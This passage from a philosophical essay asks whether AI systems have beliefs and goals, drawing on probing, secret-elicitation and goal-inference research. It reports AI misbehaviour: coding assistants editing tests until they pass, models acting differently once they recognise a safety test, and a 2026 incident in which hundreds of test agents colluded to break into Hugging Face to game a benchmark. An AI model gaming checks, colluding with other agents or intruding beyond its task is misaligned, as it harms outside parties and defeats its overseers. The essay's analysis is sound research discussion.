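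A mild realist can accept both requirements, because both show up in behaviour. If the program clears pawns out of the queen's way, avoids early exchanges of queens, and becomes more cautious after losing several games, ascribing the belief predicts much more than the plain description "its queen comes out early" does. But if the program only brings out its queen, the plain description works just as well, and there is no more reason to ascribe a belief to it than to the assistant that copied a template. Dennett's example is therefore weaker than it looks, though even the richer version wouldn't require an inner sentence about queens.

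Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, used Dennett's idea to criticise an assumption behind some research on language models. Researchers have found many directions in models' activations that correspond to recognisable things, such as Arabic text, and they call these directions features. Some hope to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. They have argued that many more features must exist, because models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. Smith points out that this follows only if a model needs a feature for everything it knows.

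He summarises Dennett's reason for doubting this. A chess player may well have an inner picture of the board, but then something has to decide how to move the pieces in it. If that required another inner picture, the explanation would never end, so at some point the player must be able to decide without one. Knowledge of how a knight moves, for example, could consist of many separate circuits and habits, with no single state that represents the rule.

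Lewis Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a trained network with a search through possible moves. Researchers can read some of its evaluations of positions from the network. But suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep found a better outcome for that move. The system will have some record of the choice, but the reason for it may not be represented in anything smaller than the whole system. Smith concludes that finding features is a good way to discover examples of worrying behaviour, but can't guarantee that none remain.

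Lewis Smith and colleagues later described two cases in which a probe for deception would fail. The simpler is a table of stored replies, like Block's machine. Nothing in how the replies are stored would distinguish lies from other replies, so a classifier trained on some of the lies could not find the rest. The other is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which a piece moves aside so that the piece behind it can attack. An opponent can rely on this habit even if each attack comes from a separate search and no component represents discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work in exactly this way, but they offer the example as proof that a pattern in behaviour needn't have a common inner cause.

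A mild realist should draw different conclusions from these two failures. The stored replies don't depend on one another, so there was probably no belief for the probe to miss. The chess program does have the pattern, and the probe misses it.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without relying on what it says. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. Nobody told the probe which answers were right. If *p* is its probability for "yes" and *q* its probability for "no", training made this quantity as small as possible:

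(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when the probe is confident, giving one answer a probability near zero. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers, so it looked like a way to recover what the model knew but didn't say.

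In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method does not single out truth. A probe can get the best possible score by detecting any property that some questions have and others lack, such as ending with the word "banana". If it sets *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 for questions that have the property, and *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 for the rest, the quantity is zero for every question, even though the probe ignores whether the answers are true. When Farquhar and colleagues added random words to the questions, probes often learned to detect those words. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, probes tended to pick up that opinion, much as a human simulator would.

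In the same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this method and another and found that probes could fail on simple negations. A system that believes Paris is in France should treat "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, so a probe that gets only one of these right has not found the belief. Burns and colleagues showed that activations contain a signal that often matches the truth, but not that the models used this signal to decide what to do.

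### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers usually can't check an elicitation method against what a model knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to know particular facts and deny knowing them. One model learned from 500 examples in which its advice always suited a user of one gender, male or female, though no example stated which. Another gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without using it. A third obeyed hidden instructions, such as to reply in Polish, but refused to reveal them. These instructions were written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into jumbled letters and digits.

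The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, they asked new questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender but which gave no hint of it. The original model did little better than chance, while the trained model did about as well as the original did when told the gender. Because this pattern predicts behaviour, a mild realist can say that the model that gives advice for women believes the user is a woman, even while it denies having any information about her gender.

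A sceptic could answer that "it gives advice for women" predicts the same replies. Researchers could decide between the descriptions by having a user mention that he is a man. If the advice changes, the model is using a belief about the user that it can revise. If the model keeps recommending women's clothes, the sceptic's description is better.

Cywiński and colleagues then asked a smaller model to guess each secret using various methods. When the secret-keeping models refused to answer direct questions, the most effective methods were to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or to have it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods, which did not involve looking inside the models, revealed the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. They worked less well for the secret word, though asking for it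 in another language helped. What a model would say in other circumstances is also behaviour, so a mild realist can count these results as part of the pattern.

Methods that read the activations also helped, but less. During an ordinary conversation, the words predicted from a model's middle layers often revealed the secret, while the same readings from the original model generally didn't help. Direct questions were harder because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which leaves nothing about it in the activations to read. The information is still in the model's weights and will affect its next piece of advice, so a failed reading during a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the belief.

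Internal methods can also look better than they are. In an earlier version of the experiment, they worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its training had included no ordinary conversation, which biased its activations towards the secret. For the published results, the researchers added at least ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material to the training data. The earlier readings did reveal the secret, but partly reflected how the researchers had trained the model.

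### Thoughts a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied what Anthropic's Claude models are ready to say but may not be saying. For each word or piece of a word, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce it, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts so that it did not depend on any one context. This gave them a direction in the activations for each word. Researchers can use these directions to see which words the model is ready to say and to replace one with another.

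For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readings, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the replacement produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

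They also tested whether one state could affect several kinds of answer. Swapping "France" for "China" changed what the model said about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the method reads numbers badly. Even so, the successful swaps show a kind of connection between answers that Block's machine lacks. Changing the state changed the model's answers as a change of belief would, so the state is more than a readable signal.

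Gurnee and colleagues also found that a probe can identify the right concept mainly from activations that barely affect the answer. They built ordinary probes for unspoken steps such as "spider" and split each probe into a part made up of the word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but exchanging that part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Exchanging the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent once the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the word directions.

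In another experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Before the replacement, "Spanish" had been about equally readable in every task, but it affected only some of them. After the replacement, neither "it thinks the passage is French" nor "it thinks the passage is Spanish" predicts everything the model does. A mild realist should say that the model has no single belief about the language, and describe which tasks follow "French" and which follow "Spanish".

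The model can also use information that isn't ready to be put into words. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Cummins's requirement fits this result well. While the model is only breaking lines, the width isn't available as a premise for other reasoning, and "it breaks lines at this width" predicts its behaviour as well as ascribing a belief would. Once the model can report the width and reason from it, ascribing a belief becomes more useful.

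The method can reveal things that models don't say. In some safety tests, the readings contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it hadn't before. This suggests that recognising the test had affected its behaviour. Similar experiments might help show whether the model that played the guard under the White House thought the scene was fictional. But as Chalmers warned, a single word doesn't reveal an attitude, and the model may only be considering whether the situation is fake.

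*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. In their own contribution, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache welcome the method as a way to see what Claude "thinks" even when it doesn't report it. They also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. What a model would say about itself may therefore be wrong.

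In the vault, researchers could look for a direction corresponding to "tampered", reverse it, and see whether the predictor now expects the picture to change when the robot arm hits the pedestal. If it does, the predictor was using the information, and a reporter that says the diamond is safe is leaving it out. If nothing changes, the predictor may still represent the tampering tacitly, or in terms that match no human word. Researchers would then have to check whether its predictions in other situations depend on the tampering. If they don't, a mild realist has no reason to say that the predictor knows about it, and the owner will need some other way to check on the diamond.

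## Is there a fact about what an AI system is aiming at?

Christiano and colleagues set aside the question of what the system guarding the diamond was trying to do. That question matters a great deal to a programmer whose assistant keeps editing a failing test until it passes. Clearer instructions may help if the assistant is aiming for working code, but if it is aiming only for a passing result, it will probably find another way to get one.

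Dennett's chess player guessed what the computer was aiming at and checked the guess against its moves. Researchers have since turned this method into calculations, which make it easier to see how much the answer depends on which guesses the observer considers.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compared two ways of explaining how something moves. A device reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules, while an agent does what will bring it closer to a goal. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes.

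They calculated how probable the observed moves were on each explanation, averaging over all the devices and all the agents they had allowed. Call these probabilities *D* and *A*. If both explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the triangle is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of those moves was about 1 in 82,000 if the triangle was an agent and 1 in 77 million if it was a device. Both are small because any particular sequence of moves is unlikely, but the first is about 940 times larger, so the triangle is almost certainly an agent. When it ran in circles instead, its moves were hundreds of millions of times more probable if it was a device.

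In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned to a different one before reaching it. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the devices explain these moves about a trillion times better than the agents do. If an agent may occasionally change its goal, the agents explain the same moves about 700 trillion times better than the devices do. Only the list of permitted agents differs between the two calculations.

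The list of goals also matters when the triangle follows the walls. Orseau and colleagues think we are no longer tempted to say that it wants to avoid them once we see that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its path. Their calculation also classifies the triangle as a device. However, the calculation could not have detected a desire to avoid walls, because each of the four goals they allowed was to reach one of the balloons.

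Comparing two explanations produces a winner even when both are bad. After 100 random moves, the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. Recording the moves took about 204 bits with the device explanation and about 208 with the agent explanation. Simply listing them takes 200 bits, two for each choice among four directions. By Dennett's standard, neither explanation captured a real pattern, so a mild realist should include the plain list in the comparison.

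Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. They place the thermostat on the borderline between reacting and having a goal, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A system can have a goal even if it does no planning internally, as with a network that plays Go without looking ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions would mean listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win" is a very short description.

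This doesn't make goals a matter of taste. Once someone has fixed the list of hypotheses, the calculation has one right answer, and people can discover that they left out a good hypothesis. Dennett counted undiscovered patterns as real, so by his standard the triangle that switched goals was an agent all along, even if an observer had considered only agents with one goal.

### How well a goal predicts a mouse

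MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classing it as goal-directed or not. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. It then considers model mice that get the cheese with every possible rate of success and are otherwise as random as they can be. The score shows how much better the best of these models predicts the real mouse than random guessing does:

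score = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q*(*d*) is the probability a model assigns to the decision the mouse actually makes, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all the mouse's decisions, and E averages over how the mouse behaves. "Max" selects the best model.

For this mouse, the best model also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. In bits, the first mouse scores 0.28 per decision. The best code would save the same amount per dot on a bar-code frame with 20 per cent noise, so the score is Dennett's test for patterns applied to goals.

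Researchers who don't know a system's utility function can search a family of functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour, but it may not be the one they expect. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a program moving around a grid beside a cliff. They widened the target from one square to four and had the program behave optimally for each target. As the target became easier to hit, the score for the true target fell, because success was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best utility function stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares, as if it wanted only those. Similarly, developers might reward an assistant for working code and find that "it wants these particular tests to pass" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants the code to work".

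The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. They also prove that the measure can't always separate means from ends. If an assistant's work affects the programmer's approval only through the test results, the assistant will score at least as high for wanting particular test results as for wanting approval.

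A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the models include mice that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. This correction is sensible, but it adds the assumption that things generally try to get what they want.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

A result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows why this assumption matters. They studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. They modelled a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation according to what it is worth to that person, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills and biases.

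A reward function and a planner are compatible with someone's behaviour if, together, they produce it. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a compatible planner, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese could have any of these combinations:

| What the mouse wants | How it acts on what it wants |
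|---|---|
| Cheese | It works out how to get what it wants and does that |
| Nothing | It makes the same moves whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It always does what it wants most at that moment |
| Not to make exactly those moves | It always does what it wants least at that moment |
| To avoid cheese | It works out how to get what it wants and does the opposite |

When explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the reward function and the planner. One short further instruction is enough to compute the behaviour from these two, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three of the strange combinations are just the behaviour plus a short addition, such as "it wants nothing and does this", so they are among the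 simplest explanations available. Similarly, the description of a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and does the opposite of what it should is only slightly longer than that of a mouse that wants cheese, because it just adds "not" in two places.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for people, the sensible explanation is probably much more complicated than the strange ones. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each offer reflects a taste for chocolate and how much reflects the number. A complete record of the offers isn't enough to determine this, and people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture has little force for the mouse, since "it wants cheese" is about as simple as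 any other explanation of what it does.

Their result matters in practice for any system that tries to help a person by working out that person's goals. If the system knows nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever it does, some goal fits everything the person has done and, measured by that goal, the system's loss is at least half the largest possible.

### Is this Ella's case again?

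Brown and Jones, the two gamblers who interpreted Ella, sometimes made different predictions about her. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more general than Ella's case in one respect, because they assume the observer already knows what someone would do in every situation, so no further behaviour could favour one explanation over another.

But Brown and Jones both treated Ella as someone who mostly does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. Describing a mouse as wanting to avoid cheese but always doing the opposite of what it should doesn't treat the mouse that way. To use this description, an observer has to work out what a mouse that wanted cheese would do. A mild realist can reject it because, on this view, having a goal means being predictable as something that pursues the goal more or less rationally. The same reason rules out describing the mouse as always doing what it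 wants least. Describing it as wanting nothing treats it as a device, so that isn't a rival account of its goals.

A mouse that wants, at every moment, to make exactly the move it makes is perfectly rational, so the assumption of rationality doesn't exclude it. But nobody can say what the mouse wants without first knowing what it does, and the same is true of Dennett's lectern that wants to stay where it is. Researchers can exclude such a mouse by requiring goals to be about outcomes rather than the system's own actions, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

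So two modest assumptions remove every strange combination in the table. Observers who accept both can still disagree about how rational a system is. Many methods assume that mistakes are random, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a coding assistant leaves the documentation out of date in nine projects out of ten. If its mistakes are random, it doesn't care about documentation, but if it loses track of long tasks, it may care and forget. The programmer can test this by giving it shorter tasks. If it then updates the documentation every time, the second interpretation is better.

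Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. A mild realist can accept this and say that a system has a goal if every admissible interpretation that treats the system as reasonably rational includes that goal. If observers can't agree on whether something is a bias or a preference even after every experiment has been done, there is probably no fact about it.

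Engineers can also look for one part of a system that evaluates outcomes and another that searches for ways to reach them. If changing the first part systematically redirects the search, they have good evidence about what the system is aiming at. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because it is only about inferring goals from behaviour.

### Parrots and property rights

People can simply ask a language model what it would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Since models don't always answer the same way, they gave each outcome *x* an average value μ and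 a variance σ²:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the model should choose each half the time. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, it should choose the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

A function of this kind fitted the answers of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and are not just repeating opinions. They also report some troubling values, including cases in which models valued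 AI systems above people.

A consistent ranking is a real pattern. There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so recording a choice for each pair takes 124,750 bits. If a model followed one ranking perfectly, recording the ranking would take only about 3,800 bits. But the pattern is in answers to questions, and someone can rank 500 holiday destinations consistently without planning to visit any of them. To count as a goal, a preference also has to help predict how the model acts when its actions can affect the outcome. A model might also rank outcomes by how good most people would think they are. Its answers would be highly consistent, but we could explain them by saying that it gives the answers people would approve of, without ascribing to it any desire for the outcomes.

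Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the way a choice is presented can also affect the answers of both people and models, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a reasonable way to detect a preference despite a habit of choosing the first option, but it can hide the habit. A model that always answers "A" will look indifferent between all the options. A model that chooses the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second will look the same as one that chooses it 70 per cent of the time in either position.

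Researchers could test preferences as Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs, by fitting a utility function to a model's answers to one wording of the questions and using it to predict the answers to another. This would show which preferences are stable enough to be worth ascribing. A model whose answers changed with the wording could still have preferences, since people's statements about their own values also change with the order of the questions.

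The strongest evidence that changing a model's set-up can change what it pursues comes from its behavior. In 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model under test would break into computer systems outside its task. With the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate in the plainer set-up used for research. Someone who ascribes the same goals to the network in both set-ups will predict its behavior badly in at least one of them.

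### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI made that measurement after an incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which some tasks were impossible. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The main published accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass the test without doing the tasks as intended, but differ about what they hoped to find at Hugging Face.

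In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. In its August technical report, OpenAI similarly described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and as an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without completing the task in the intended way.

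The research organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Well before the attack, agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about the test that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answer and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped that records of other runs at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

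The two motives lead to different predictions:

| What researchers could do | If the agents mainly wanted answers | If they mainly wanted to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Give them the answers | They lose interest in Hugging Face | They still want to get in |
| Convince them that only the answer counts | Those without an answer keep looking | Those with an answer submit it and stop |
| Check what they look for once inside | Solutions to their tasks | Details of how the test is scored |

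To some extent, the first of these experiments has already happened. The agents had a way to produce the answers and attacked anyway, which is good evidence for METR's interpretation. OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to convince the scorer that they had not cheated, though it doesn't give this as the reason for the attack.

OpenAI's account has some support too. Its researchers reviewed the models' training and found that cheating had increased and mostly consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files. METR traces the first interest in Hugging Face to an agent that thought a dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test might be useful. The search for useful material may therefore explain why agents first turned to Hugging Face, while the scorer explains why hundreds later joined the attack.

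The agents' written reasoning is important but not conclusive evidence. METR's team had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. This was so much material that the team had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its investigation focused on the week of the attack and did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's own report contains almost none, a lack criticised in the online post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Outsiders can therefore check little of METR's interpretation and almost none of OpenAI's.

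Better evidence could decide this dispute, unlike Ella's case. OpenAI could repeat the test in a properly isolated environment and tell some agents truthfully how it would score them. Which side is right also affects what OpenAI should do. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted them, but if they wanted to get past an imagined check, explaining the scoring and removing the impossible tasks would help more.

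There may still be no single motive that all 700 agents shared. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help one another. Some even ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which seems to show that they cared about more than their own scores. But other agents deliberately recruited ones with little time left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score would then have had no reason to refuse, but no reason to volunteer either, so the best interpretation of these agents probably includes some aim of helping the group.

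### Do such systems have goals of their own?

Many people would say that the agents had no goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that people often assume language models have no values in any meaningful sense. On this view, the only goals were those of OpenAI, which set the test and rewarded the models during training, and the agents did what their training had made them likely to do.

A mild realist can agree that training produced the behaviour, just as evolution and upbringing produce human desires, but the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is now. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could do the tasks, and the agents' instructions said that they would fail if they used another method. The agents looked for other ways to pass, so they were not simply pursuing OpenAI's goal.

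The agents' mistake about the scorer is the best evidence that they had a goal. They spent days trying to get around a check that, on METR's account, did not exist. The actual scoring does not explain this effort, and a simple tendency to do whatever earned a reward would have led them to submit the answers they had. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass, and that they believed the scorer would examine their methods, could have predicted that they would not submit those answers. A general habit of covering up shortcuts, learned in training, would explain some of what they did, but not why they concentrated on the particular check they had read about.

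The word "own" can also mean that a goal lasts. A person's desire to be rich usually survives a change of job, whereas the agents' willingness to break into other systems depended heavily on their instructions and surroundings. The mild realist should therefore ascribe the goal of passing by any means to those agents in that test, and not to the trained network wherever it runs. The network might also have more lasting goals, but the attack alone doesn't show that it does.

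Others may mean that nothing matters to the agents, so they would not be disappointed to fail. Mild realism doesn't settle whether that is true. A chess computer wants to win in the sense that assuming it does helps its opponent predict its moves, whether or not it would mind losing. People who reserve the word "goal" for things that can mind failing are asking a different question, and the answer would not have helped anyone predict the attack.

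The programmer whose assistant keeps editing its tests can use the same approach by deleting the tests and asking for working code. If the assistant wants the code to work, it should write some tests of its own, or at least run the program. If it only wanted a passing result, it has no tests left to pass and will probably hand over its first draft.
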